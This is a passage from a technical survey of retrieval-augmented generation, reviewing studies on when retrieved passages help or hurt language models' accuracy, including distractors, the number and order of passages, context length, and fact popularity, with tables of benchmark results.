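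completion = KL( P_R(r) ‖ p(r | z) )

contradiction = KL( P_R(r) ‖ p(r | z*) )

Completion measures how poorly the model's own concept z predicts the passages. A high value means the passages contain something the model lacks, which the theory counts as the benefit of retrieval. Contradiction measures how poorly the model predicts the passages even after it adopts their shared concept. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the model's resistance to text that conflicts with its knowledge, and count it as the harm.

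In the derivation, n passages multiply the weight of each of the model's own concepts, relative to z*, by about e^(−n × (completion − contradiction)). With five passages and completion 0.5 higher than contradiction, the factor is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, and the retrieved text dominates. If contradiction is 0.5 higher instead, the factor is about 12 and the model's own knowledge dominates.

Both divergences are hard to compute in a running system, so Xu and colleagues replace them with two distances. D is the distance between the prediction with retrieval and the distribution of the retrieved text. M is the distance between the prediction with retrieval and the closed-book prediction. They prove that D lies within √(2 × contradiction) of the size of the memory part of the mixture. That part shrinks as completion grows relative to contradiction. They then argue that completion minus contradiction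 rises, approximately, as D falls, and that completion and contradiction are equal when D = M. The theory therefore predicts that retrieval helps a token when D is smaller than M and harms it when D is larger.

The proof models text as a hidden Markov process, in which each token depends on a hidden state and the concept z governs how the states follow one another. It assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability under z*, and that the marker between passages is unmistakable and has a probability within fixed bounds. These assumptions let the proof treat the passages as independent given the concept. The proof also drops constant factors, so its result is approximate. Contradictory search results fit this framework even less well, because they may not share a single concept.

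A larger problem is that the rule does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the right dose is 30 mg. Without retrieval, the model gives 30 mg a probability of 0.8 and 45 mg a probability of 0.2. The passage strongly favours 45 mg (0.9 to 0.1), and with retrieval the model gives 45 mg a probability of 0.7 and 30 mg a probability of 0.3. D is |0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.4, and M is |0.7 − 0.2| + |0.3 − 0.8| = 1.0. The rule counts this as a benefit, even though the passage changed the model's answer from right to wrong. The theory works to the extent that models resist false text. In ClashEval, GPT-4o resisted only about a third of the time.

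Xu and colleagues tested the rule on cases where the model predicted the next token correctly either with retrieval or without it, but not both. They scored it by AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. On Natural Questions it reached 57.9 with OPT-6.7B, 58.5 with Mistral-7B and 70.5 with Llama-2-7B. The best competing method, which compares ten sampled outputs, reached 56.2, 57.4 and 69.7. The advantage was larger on encyclopedia text, where Llama-2-7B scored 81.9 against 75.0.

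They also built Tok-RAG, which generates with and without the passages in parallel and applies the rule wherever the two outputs disagree. It estimates the distribution of the retrieved text from the model's attention to the passages. On TriviaQA, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 43.8% to 53.5% when all the passages were irrelevant and from 81.9% to 85.7% when none were. Those tests varied the share of irrelevant passages, so they provide little evidence of how it handles passages that state a false answer.

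### One altered passage among several

Retrieved sets usually mix good and bad passages. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, measured the effect of altering one document in a set from which the question was answerable. They made three kinds of alteration. For a question about the world's tallest building, a conflicting document names Taipei 101 instead of the Burj Khalifa, and a negated one denies that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest. An adversarial document makes a similar statement about a different subject without contradicting the answer. The table gives the accuracy of an untuned model, in percent:

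| Question set | Questions | Unaltered | Conflicting | Adversarial | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 57 | 35.09 | 22.81 | 24.56 | 49.12 |
| NQ-wiki | 327 | 32.42 | 24.46 | 29.97 | 54.74 |
| WebQ | 264 | 24.24 | 20.45 | 22.35 | 46.21 |
| NQ-google | 30 | 23.33 | 20.00 | 13.33 | 43.33 |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.00 | 8.00 | 16.00 | 48.00 |

On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the conflicting document caused a net loss of seven right answers out of 57, and the adversarial one caused a net loss of six. Those counts are too small to estimate the size of the loss precisely, but accuracy fell on all five sets. On NQ-wiki, the largest set, it fell 8 points with conflicting documents and 2.5 points with adversarial ones.

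Negated documents raised accuracy on every set. Won and colleagues attribute this to models relying on word overlap and memory. A sentence denying that the Burj Khalifa is the tallest building still puts the right name in the prompt, so a model that overlooks the denial answers correctly. Reader models tested by Amiraz and colleagues made the same kind of mistake with hedged passages, but it hurt them because those passages contained the wrong name.

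One proposed remedy is a small classifier, the Sieve, that checks the set of documents before the main model reads it. The Sieve has 149 million parameters and was trained to separate consistent sets from sets containing a conflicting document. Only sets it classifies as consistent are passed to the Sage, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers or abstains. On MedQA, this system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for a model trained to abstain on its own, but its coverage of the answerable questions was 86.2%, down from 91.4%.

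The classifier can also try to repair a flagged set of five documents by removing each one in turn and checking whether the conflict is gone. With this method, accuracy on 113 flagged questions from NQ-google rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. But removing either of two contradictory documents makes a set consistent, so the classifier must have used some other clue to tell which one was false. That clue could have come from other documents that agreed with the right answer, or from some trait of the machine-written text. A real outdated page would lack that trait, and Won and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors cannot represent all natural ones.

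### Scoring passages before answering

Other systems score each retrieved document separately and pass on only the best. Some repeat the scoring or have several models debate the evidence. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work is useful. They had a language model rate each document's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, put the five highest-rated documents in the prompt, and compared the results with those from using the first five documents in their original order. The same model did the scoring and the answering, and they repeated the test with five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

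One pass raised average accuracy across the five models by 3.3 points on CONFLICTS, a set of 237 questions whose Google results disagree. It added 2.7 points on open questions from Natural Questions and 1.0 on RAMDocs, which combines misinformation, unrelated text, and evidence about different people or things that share a name. All three gains were statistically reliable, but individual models varied. On CONFLICTS, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 69.6% to 76.4%, while Mistral-7B fell from 65.8% to 63.7%.

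RAMDocs left little room for improvement because its original document order already puts a correct document first in 476 of 500 cases. Scores were also low, between 14% and 23%, partly because a reply must contain every valid answer and most questions have several.

The gains were larger on two other datasets, tested only with Mistral-7B. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 24.0% on MuSiQue's multi-step questions and from 45.4% to 52.8% on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. Scoring also helped more when the prompt had room for fewer documents. On CONFLICTS, when the prompt held only three documents, Llama-3.1-70B gained 11.4 points from scoring and Mistral-7B gained 7.6. With room for ten, which was enough for nearly every document, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 1.3 points.

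Averaging three ratings brought no reliable improvement, nor did adding a check for consistency between documents or a step that favoured recent information and the majority view. Small rerankers that score relevance without a language model's judgement did about as well as the language model's ratings. With Mistral-7B on CONFLICTS, a reranker with 33 million parameters scored 68.4%, compared with 63.7% for the language model's own ratings.

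A controlled test with Mistral-7B on 500 TriviaQA questions shows how much of the harm remains. Lee and colleagues added five passages to each question's evidence, either taken from other questions or written to support a plausible wrong answer:

| Selection method | Passages from other questions (% correct) | Passages with a wrong answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | 71.4 | 41.6 |
| One relevance rating per document | 78.2 | 47.8 |
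| One quality rating per document | 77.2 | 51.4 |

Without scoring, accuracy was 30 points lower with the false passages than with the unrelated ones. One scoring pass recovered 6 to 10 points, but the gap stayed at 26 to 30 points. A relevance rating can do little about a false passage, because the top score goes to text that directly answers the question, and a fabricated answer does that as well as a true one.

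## The number, order and length of passages

Most systems fix the number of passages given to the reader, k, in advance. A larger k makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but it also adds distractors and makes the prompt longer.

The earlier formula, accuracy = rs + (1 − r)i, shows how the two effects can trade off. Suppose ten passages give sufficient context for 80% of questions, and the reader correctly answers 65% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Increasing k to 40 might raise the share with sufficient context to 90%, but if the extra passages cut accuracy on questions with sufficient context to 55%, overall accuracy falls to 50.5%. The larger k improves overall accuracy only if the reader still correctly answers at least 59% of the questions with sufficient context.

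### Why accuracy rises and then falls

*Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy on Natural Questions changes with the number of retrieved passages for four reader models from 2024: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the embedding retriever E5, accuracy rose as passages were added, then dropped sharply or levelled off. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell slightly at the end. E5 was the stronger retriever, with a recall at 40 of 0.90 against 0.73 for BM25.

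One reason for the earlier peak is that a strong retriever has usually found the answer within the first few passages, so later ones add little except distractors. A weak retriever is still finding new evidence further down its list. Jin and colleagues emphasize the distractors themselves. They gave reader models one gold passage and a growing number of passages without the answer, either retrieved by E5, Contriever or BM25 or sampled at random. Accuracy generally fell as the number grew, and E5's passages lowered it more than BM25's or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones.

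A stronger retriever is still the better choice despite the steeper fall. Between 5 and 40 passages, Gemma-2-9B scored about 52% to 55% with E5 and about 36% to 44% with BM25, so the choice of retriever mattered more than the number of passages.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on questions paired with retrieved passages, drawn from four datasets, and tested them on other datasets. The tuned models scored higher than the ordinary chat versions on every test set, and their scores generally fell less as the number of passages grew. Training the models to write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages before answering raised scores again, but required them to generate more text.

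For Gemma-2-9B, training with 40 passages, about as many as its context window holds, gave the best results at every k tested. Training on passages from both BM25 and E5 also worked best with two retrievers not used in training.

### Readers that peak early

The best number of passages also depends on the model that reads them. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) tested models from four families with up to 50 passages from the retriever ColBERT. GPT-3.5 and two Flan models improved steadily and then levelled off, and scored best with ten passages or more. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Claude Haiku peaked at fewer than five passages and then declined. On biomedical questions, the Flan models peaked at a single passage but still levelled off afterwards.

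The size of the context window did not predict which group a model fell into. Claude Haiku had the largest window, at 200,000 tokens, and did best with one passage or none. The Flan models had the smallest, at 2,000. Cutting Llama-2's input from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 made almost no difference on questions about Wikipedia.

Some reader models did worse with retrieval than without it, even when the retriever had found a gold passage. On Natural Questions items whose results included a gold passage, Claude Haiku dropped below its closed-book score with five passages or fewer, and Llama-3 did so with ten. GPT-3.5 and the Flan models stayed above theirs. On HotpotQA items whose results included every gold passage, Claude Haiku dropped below its closed-book score later, between five and ten passages. Hsia and colleagues suggest that several gold passages give a model more to rely on before the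 noise outweighs them.

Hsia and colleagues scored replies by token-level F1, which penalises extra words. If some models wrote longer replies when given more text, part of the decline would reflect length rather than accuracy.

### A theoretical ceiling on k

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical reason why extra retrieved text can stop helping. They treat each retrieved text as a solved example, with an input x (a list of d numbers) and an output y. The output is a linear function of the input plus noise, y = x · β + noise, and the model has to predict the output for the query x_q. Its prompt holds m ordinary examples, drawn at random, and n retrieved ones, whose inputs lie close to the query. The model is a single layer of linear attention, whose weights do not change:

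prediction = w × Σ (x_q · x_i) × y_i, with w = m / ((m + d + 1)(m + n))

Each example counts for more the better its input lines up with the query, but w is the same for all of them. When the retrieved inputs are very close to the query, the expected error is, up to constant factors,

σ² + dmσ²/(m + n)² + d²nσᵣ²/(m + n)² + |β|² × [d/m + d² × (n/(m + n))²]

Here σ² is the noise in ordinary outputs and σᵣ² is the noise in retrieved ones. The first term is noise in the query's own output, which no prompt can remove. The next two terms come from noise in the examples, and both eventually shrink as n grows.

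The final term instead rises towards d²|β|² as n increases. The weight w suits inputs that point in all directions, but retrieved inputs all point roughly the same way as the query, so their products with the query are large and the sum overshoots the right answer. In this model, averaging over more retrieved examples cannot remove this error, however many are added.

The best number of retrieved examples is then at most of the order of

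1 + σ²/(d|β|²) − σᵣ²/|β|²

This number falls as the retrieved examples get noisier and rises as the ordinary examples do. It does not grow with m, and it is close to 1 when there is little noise. The improvement over using no retrieved examples shrinks as 1/m², so retrieval helps least when the prompt already has many ordinary examples.

Real search results also get worse further down the list. Guo and colleagues model this by letting both an example's distance from the query and the noise in its output grow with its rank i, in proportion to i^q. The exponent q sets how quickly quality declines. For any q above zero, the systematic part of the error now grows without limit as n increases. Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, give the ceiling that follows from this analysis as

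n* = Θ(d^(1/(2q)))

where n* is the largest useful number of retrieved examples, d is the number of values in each input, and Θ means that the two sides grow together up to a constant factor. The ceiling is roughly the point at which n^(2q) becomes as large as d. Ignoring the constant, an input of 10,000 values gives a ceiling of 10,000 examples if q is 0.5, 100 if q is 1 and only 10 if q is 2. The faster the results deteriorate, the fewer are worth including.

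Experiments by Guo and colleagues only partly support the theory. They tested two older readers, ATLAS and RAVEN, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When the retrieved texts were solved questions from the training data, accuracy rose quickly, then fell after about 20 examples on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. When the texts were Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slowly and steadily up to 40 passages, the most they tried. Accuracy therefore peaked only with solved examples, the case the theory directly describes. Guo and colleagues think this is because Wikipedia is large enough to keep supplying relevant text, whereas the training set soon runs out of similar questions.

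Lad and Hao trace the growing error to the equal weighting rather than to the noisy results. When the quality of the examples declined with rank, a simple average, like the attention layer above, got worse without limit as n grew, even when every example came from the right source. On the same examples, the error of ordinary least squares, which fits the linear function directly, shrank in proportion to d/n for every value of q. Weighting the examples by reliability also made the average stable. In their analysis a larger d does not help the simple average, so they find no ceiling of the form above.

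The good result for least squares depends partly on the noise model. The factor that makes a distant example's output noisier also spreads its input more widely, which makes the example more informative about the function, so the two effects cancel. A low-ranked passage in a real search has no such advantage. Still, the analysis suggests that a reader that can discount unreliable passages need not have a fixed ceiling, which would fit the contrast between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. Lad and Hao leave open whether a trained attention layer learns to do this.

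### Whether order matters

Before 2025, much of the advice on arranging passages was based on an effect that Liu and colleagues named "lost in the middle". They found that a model used evidence best when it was near the beginning or end of a long prompt and worst when it was in the middle.

Jin and colleagues used this to order search results. The best passage goes first, the second best goes last, the third best goes second, and so on, which leaves the lowest-ranked passages in the middle. Five passages ranked 1 to 5 would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B with both retrievers on two question sets. The new order made almost no difference when there were few passages but consistently helped when there were many.

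Position has little effect when the prompt is short. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a reader model on MuSiQue with five passages, and exact match was 54.5% with the relevant passages at the beginning, 53.9% in the middle and 55.7% at the end.

Most studies of position move one relevant passage around among irrelevant ones. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, also moved the distractors. They sorted distractors into hard and weak by distracting effect, with the same cut-offs as Amiraz and colleagues. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, averaged over three question sets, with position 5 nearest to the question:

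| Other passages in the prompt | Relevant passage at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weak distractors | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Three weak, one hard at position 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Three weak, one hard at position 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by less than 4 points when all the distractors were weak. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by more at position 5 than in the middle. Positions that make a model more likely to use a relevant passage therefore also make it more likely to use a distractor.

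With an embedding retriever, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that retrieval lowers accuracy on those questions, but the percentage only counts questions where a hard distractor was present, and the model may still have answered many of them correctly.

They then tried several orders on the top five passages from real searches. One of them placed the highest-ranked passages in the positions where Qwen had used the relevant passage best. These are Qwen's results, in percent correct:

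| Retriever | Best passage first | Best passage last | Random order | Best passages in favoured positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| BM25 and reranker | 59.3 | 60.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| BGE | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| BGE and reranker | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |

No passage order gave significantly different results from random order. The same was true for three Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, whose scores varied by at most 2.2 points across the orders. Switching retrievers changed Qwen's accuracy by up to 20 points.

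Putting the best passage last did better than putting it first for every retriever and every reader. The advantage ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.8 points, so this is weak evidence, but the change takes almost no effort.

These results are compatible with those of Jin and colleagues, who found that reordering helped only when the prompt contained many passages. Cuconasu and colleagues tested prompts with 5 and 10 passages. They argue that beyond 10 passages, a good retriever with a reranker adds mostly irrelevant text.

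### Length without distractors

Adding passages makes the prompt both longer and noisier, so tests that vary the number of passages, k, cannot separate the two effects. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. "Retrieval" in their title means finding the evidence inside the prompt, not using a search engine. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler text between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence word for word, to check whether it could still find it.

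With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those problems fell 24.2 points. On the simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50, its score fell 59 points from 96% with about 7,000 tokens, while its copying score fell only 8 points.

Blank spaces in place of essays did less damage, but Llama's score on the adding task still fell by 48 points at 30,000 tokens. Moving the evidence next to the question did not remove the effect, since Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. In the most extreme test, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it entirely. These are the points lost with 30,000 masked tokens:

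| Task | Llama-3.1-8B without filler (%) | Points lost | Mistral-7B without filler (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 50.0 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 19.6 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 21.1 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 50.0 | 34.8 | 7.9 |

A model cannot be distracted by text it never attends to, so the loss must come from the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues link this loss to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training. That makes the result harder to apply to ordinary documents, because normal inputs don't contain thousands of masked or blank tokens.

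Larger models lost much less. With blank filler, GPT-4o's score did not change on the adding task, fell by 7 to 8.5 points on mathematics and by about 3 points or less on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on mathematics. Length also matters less for systems that search once. Ten passages of the length Jin and colleagues used, roughly 200 tokens each, come to about 2,000 tokens, which is about half the shortest masked filler that Du and colleagues tried. Length is a greater risk for search agents and systems that supply whole documents.

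When a long prompt lowers accuracy, the model can first copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from that copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's score on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a long-document test, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method depends on the model finding the evidence in the first step, which was easy in these tests but is harder when the prompt contains convincing distractors.

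A 2026 benchmark separates length from topic using whole documents. For Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, the starting point was 270 questions, each answerable from one long document. They added either two or four documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, or the same number of random documents. The random documents were distractors written into the test for other questions, so both groups had similar sources and lengths. With two added documents, the median prompt was about 85 pages in both groups. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

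| Reader | Source document only | 2 on topic | 2 random | 4 on topic | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For GPT-5 mini, documents on the right topic lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones, a statistically significant difference when both sizes were combined. For the other two models, the direction varied with the number of documents, and each difference was only a few questions. Random documents lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points for GPT-5 mini and at most about 4 for the other two. These losses are much smaller than those of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Du and colleagues tested, though the tasks differ and Luo and colleagues did not try prompts without readable text.

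### Choosing k for each question

If the best k depends on the question, a system could choose it separately each time. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a small classifier that reads the question and predicts how many reasoning steps it needs, from two to four. The system then supplies that many passages. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time across three question sets. The table compares the results with a fixed k of five, using ColBERT and a reranker on the first two sets and the reranker alone on the third, in percent exact match:

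| Method | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed k of 5 | 17.7 | 60.1 | 48.8 |
| Predicted k, highest-ranked passages | 16.2 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| Predicted k, passages chosen by a language model | 19.9 | 62.5 | 52.9 |

Simply cutting the list to the predicted number of passages lowered accuracy on two of the three sets. The classifier's mistakes were not the cause, since supplying the exact number each question needed still gave 12.8% on MuSiQue with a different retriever, compared with 14.1% for five passages. If a question needs two passages and the retriever ranks one of them fourth, keeping only the top two leaves it out.

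The method worked when a 12-billion-parameter language model read the candidates and picked the predicted number itself. The prediction contributed to the gain, because letting the language model decide how many to keep gave only 17.1% on MuSiQue. But these questions were built from a known number of steps, each with its own gold passage, so the right number of passages is unusually easy to define and learn, whereas ordinary users' questions have no such label.

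Other methods use the search results instead of the question. Adaptive-k sets the cut-off from the distribution of similarity scores. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents LDAR, a small network that takes only the similarity scores as input and selects a band of the ranked list. The band can leave out the highest-scoring passages as well as the lowest. LDAR is trained on whether the reader's answer was correct, so each reader needs a separately trained version.

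When a few passages scored much higher than the rest, LDAR tended to select a narrow band around them, and when none stood out it tended to select a wide one. It also supplied fewer passages to open models than to commercial ones on the same task. An alternative version that selected each passage separately included nearly all of them, because there were too many possible combinations to explore.

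Shim and colleagues report that LDAR beat giving the reader the full text on six benchmarks while using fewer tokens. They trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmarks, which favours a method that learns how one collection's scores relate to one reader's mistakes.

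## Which questions and models retrieval hurts

For some questions, retrieving nothing (k = 0) works best. By the earlier break-even formula, retrieval lowers accuracy once a model answers enough of the questions correctly from memory. Published tests have mostly found this when large models answer questions about well-known facts. Web search has also lowered a frontier model's accuracy on at least one kind of task, while raising it a great deal on others.

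### Well-known and obscure facts

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that several later studies reuse. Each question asks for one fact about a named subject, such as who directed a film. The researchers measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models, the best of which was OpenAI's GPT-3.

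Retrieval made little difference or lowered accuracy on questions about popular subjects. Without retrieval, larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on these subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model without retrieval scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. A 2.7-billion-parameter model beat that GPT-3 score on these questions when it was given one Wikipedia paragraph from the embedding retriever Contriever.

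The researchers also sorted GPT-3's answers by whether they were right with and without retrieval, and checked how often the retrieved paragraph contained the answer:

| Closed-book | With retrieval | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

On PopQA, which is full of questions about obscure subjects, retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. It corrected 26% of the answers GPT-3 had got wrong without retrieval, but turned 29% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, retrieval lowers overall accuracy when closed-book accuracy is above about 47%. In 86% of the cases where retrieval turned a right answer wrong, the retrieved paragraph did not contain the answer.

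PopQA favours retrieval. Maekawa and colleagues extracted facts from the introductions of Wikipedia articles and found that 65% of PopQA questions concern a subject and relation that never appear together there. For WiTQA, they sampled facts in frequency bands, from those stated fewer than five times to those stated more than 1,000 times. They tested ten models, from Flan-T5-small, with 60 million parameters, to GPT-4.

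Adding the top search result raised the accuracy of small and medium-sized models by up to 49.2%. Larger models gained less, and Llama-2 and the GPT models sometimes became less accurate. GPT-3.5 answered well from memory when Wikipedia stated a fact often, and each of the four retrievers made it less accurate on those questions. Without retrieval, its accuracy dropped sharply for facts stated fewer than ten times, and retrieval helped on those questions. A passage known to support the answer raised every model's accuracy, so the researchers attribute the losses on frequently stated facts to retrieval errors. Some of the losses were refusals, which the researchers scored as wrong answers.

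Maekawa and colleagues also found that closed-book accuracy rose steadily with the number of times Wikipedia stated a fact, but not with the number of page views for its subject. A popular page can still contain facts that few other texts repeat.

### Famous subjects with rarely stated facts

A question can be about a famous subject and still ask for something that few texts mention. Maekawa and colleagues split the WiTQA questions into four groups by whether the subject was common or rare and whether Wikipedia often or seldom stated the relation in question for that subject. They then compared how often each model answered correctly from memory with how often the top BM25 passage contained the answer.

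When the subject was common and the relation often stated, the medium-sized and large models did better from memory than with retrieval, and the GPT models scored above 80%. When both were rare, even the GPT models did poorly, and retrieval helped every model. When the subject was common but the relation rarely stated, BM25's top passage contained the answer for fewer than 60% of questions, well below the other groups, while the GPT models recalled the answer at least as often.

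Questions about well-known subjects are harder for the retriever because many passages mention the subject without answering the question. Suppose 500 passages mention a famous politician and three of them state where he studied, while four passages mention an obscure novelist and two of them state where she studied. A retriever that matched only the name would have a 0.6% chance of picking a useful passage for the politician and a 50% chance for the novelist. The other words in the question help, but less than the name does, because words such as "attend" and "institution" occur in many texts.

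The question about George H.W. Bush's education belongs to this group. Bush appears in Wikipedia more often than 89.5% of WiTQA subjects, but the pairing of Bush with a place of education appears more often than only 41.8% of pairs. GPT-3.5 answered correctly from memory, but BM25 retrieved a passage about his presidential library. In contrast, retrieval helped on a question about the novelist Ellen Litman, who appears more often than only 10.3% of subjects. GPT-3.5 answered Stanford University from memory, but it answered correctly when given the top passage, a short biography that named the University of Pittsburgh.

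This pattern is partly due to a weakness of BM25. In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two embedding retrievers trained on question-answering data, found a passage with the answer more often than any model recalled the answer. Maekawa and colleagues based their main conclusions on BM25 because GTR and BGE had been trained on questions about Wikipedia, which WiTQA also tests. Results on a company's own files would probably be closer to those for BM25, unless someone had trained a retriever on those files.

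### Why larger models have more to lose

Cao and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages from ordinary searches, and scored each model's robustness in three ways:

- The no-degradation rate, described earlier, counts the cases in which retrieval does not make the answer worse.
- Size robustness measures how often a longer list of passages does at least as well as a shorter one.
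- Order robustness measures how little the results change when the same passages appear in a different order.

Every model scored above 80% on all three. Larger models still had lower no-degradation rates, because they had more right answers to lose. If retrieval spoils 15% of every model's right answers, a model that answers 30% of questions correctly without retrieval gets worse on 4.5% of all questions, and one that answers 80% correctly gets worse on 12%, although both are equally good at resisting bad passages.

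The rate also doesn't show whether retrieval helps. With retrieval, GPT-3 lost a right answer on 10% of the PopQA questions but gained 7 points overall, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* had about the same rate and fell by 3 points. The difference comes from how many wrong answers retrieval corrected, which the rate doesn't include.

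The no-degradation rates above 80% from Cao and colleagues look much better than the results of tests that plant a bad passage in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues found that a single hard distractor lowered reader models' scores by 6 to 12 points, and GPT-4o adopted about 61% of the false values in ClashEval. Cao and colleagues instead average the harm over whatever a search returns. If a plausible false passage turns 61% of right answers wrong but appears in only 3% of searches, it lowers the no-degradation rate by less than 2 points. This average is the better guide for a system that searches a curated collection, while the planted tests are better for one that searches pages written to mislead it.

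### Retrieval from many sources at once

Most of these tests searched Wikipedia, which is also where many of the questions came from. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG in the Wild*, searched a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens drawn from ten sources, including Wikipedia, web pages, books, code and biomedical papers. The retriever was BGE, and each reader got the top five passages. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

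| Reader | Science and mathematics | Social sciences | Humanities | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.9 | +10.0 | +3.4 | +8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.1 | +10.4 | +3.8 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

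A model's prior knowledge matters more here than its size. Qwen3-4B gained much less from retrieval than Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large, because without retrieval Qwen already scored 65% on the science questions and Llama scored 47%. Retrieval changed GPT-4o's accuracy by a point or less in every subject, so it did almost no harm but added cost.

The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory. Retrieval from all ten sources raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 35% relative to its closed-book score. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 34 times its closed-book score, mostly because that score was close to zero. Wikipedia accounted for most of the benefit, even though the researchers removed the questions written from Wikipedia pages.

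Searching the wrong source was worse than not searching. With search limited to PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, GPT-4o scored a quarter lower on SimpleQA than it did without retrieval, and Qwen3-32B scored 86% lower. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GPT-4o scored 18% lower with a collection of academic papers and 4% lower with all sources combined. SciQ was scored by exact match, so part of that drop may come from wordier answers.

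A reranker barely changed these results. GPT-4o's relative gain from retrieval on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 39%, while its MMLU score stayed slightly below its closed-book score. Ranking was probably not the problem on MMLU, because GPT-4o already knew most of what the passages could have provided. The study covers models up to GPT-4o with no extended reasoning, and exams on standard academic subjects are close to a best case for answering from memory.

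### Riddles, news and private documents

Retrieval can also fail on questions that a search doesn't answer. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,191 riddles collected from native speakers in 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. The riddles are meant to take more than one web search to solve. In one German riddle, the solver has to name "the German 9/11". This requires reading the date in German order, as 9 November, and recalling that Germans call it *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate.

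GPT-5.5 answered 76.3% of the riddles correctly without searching, the second-best result among 28 model configurations. With web search, its accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Since some searches must also have corrected wrong answers, retrieval turned at least 15% of its right answers wrong. Of the new errors that native speakers classified, 39% named the wrong thing in the right category and 25% were made up or irrelevant.

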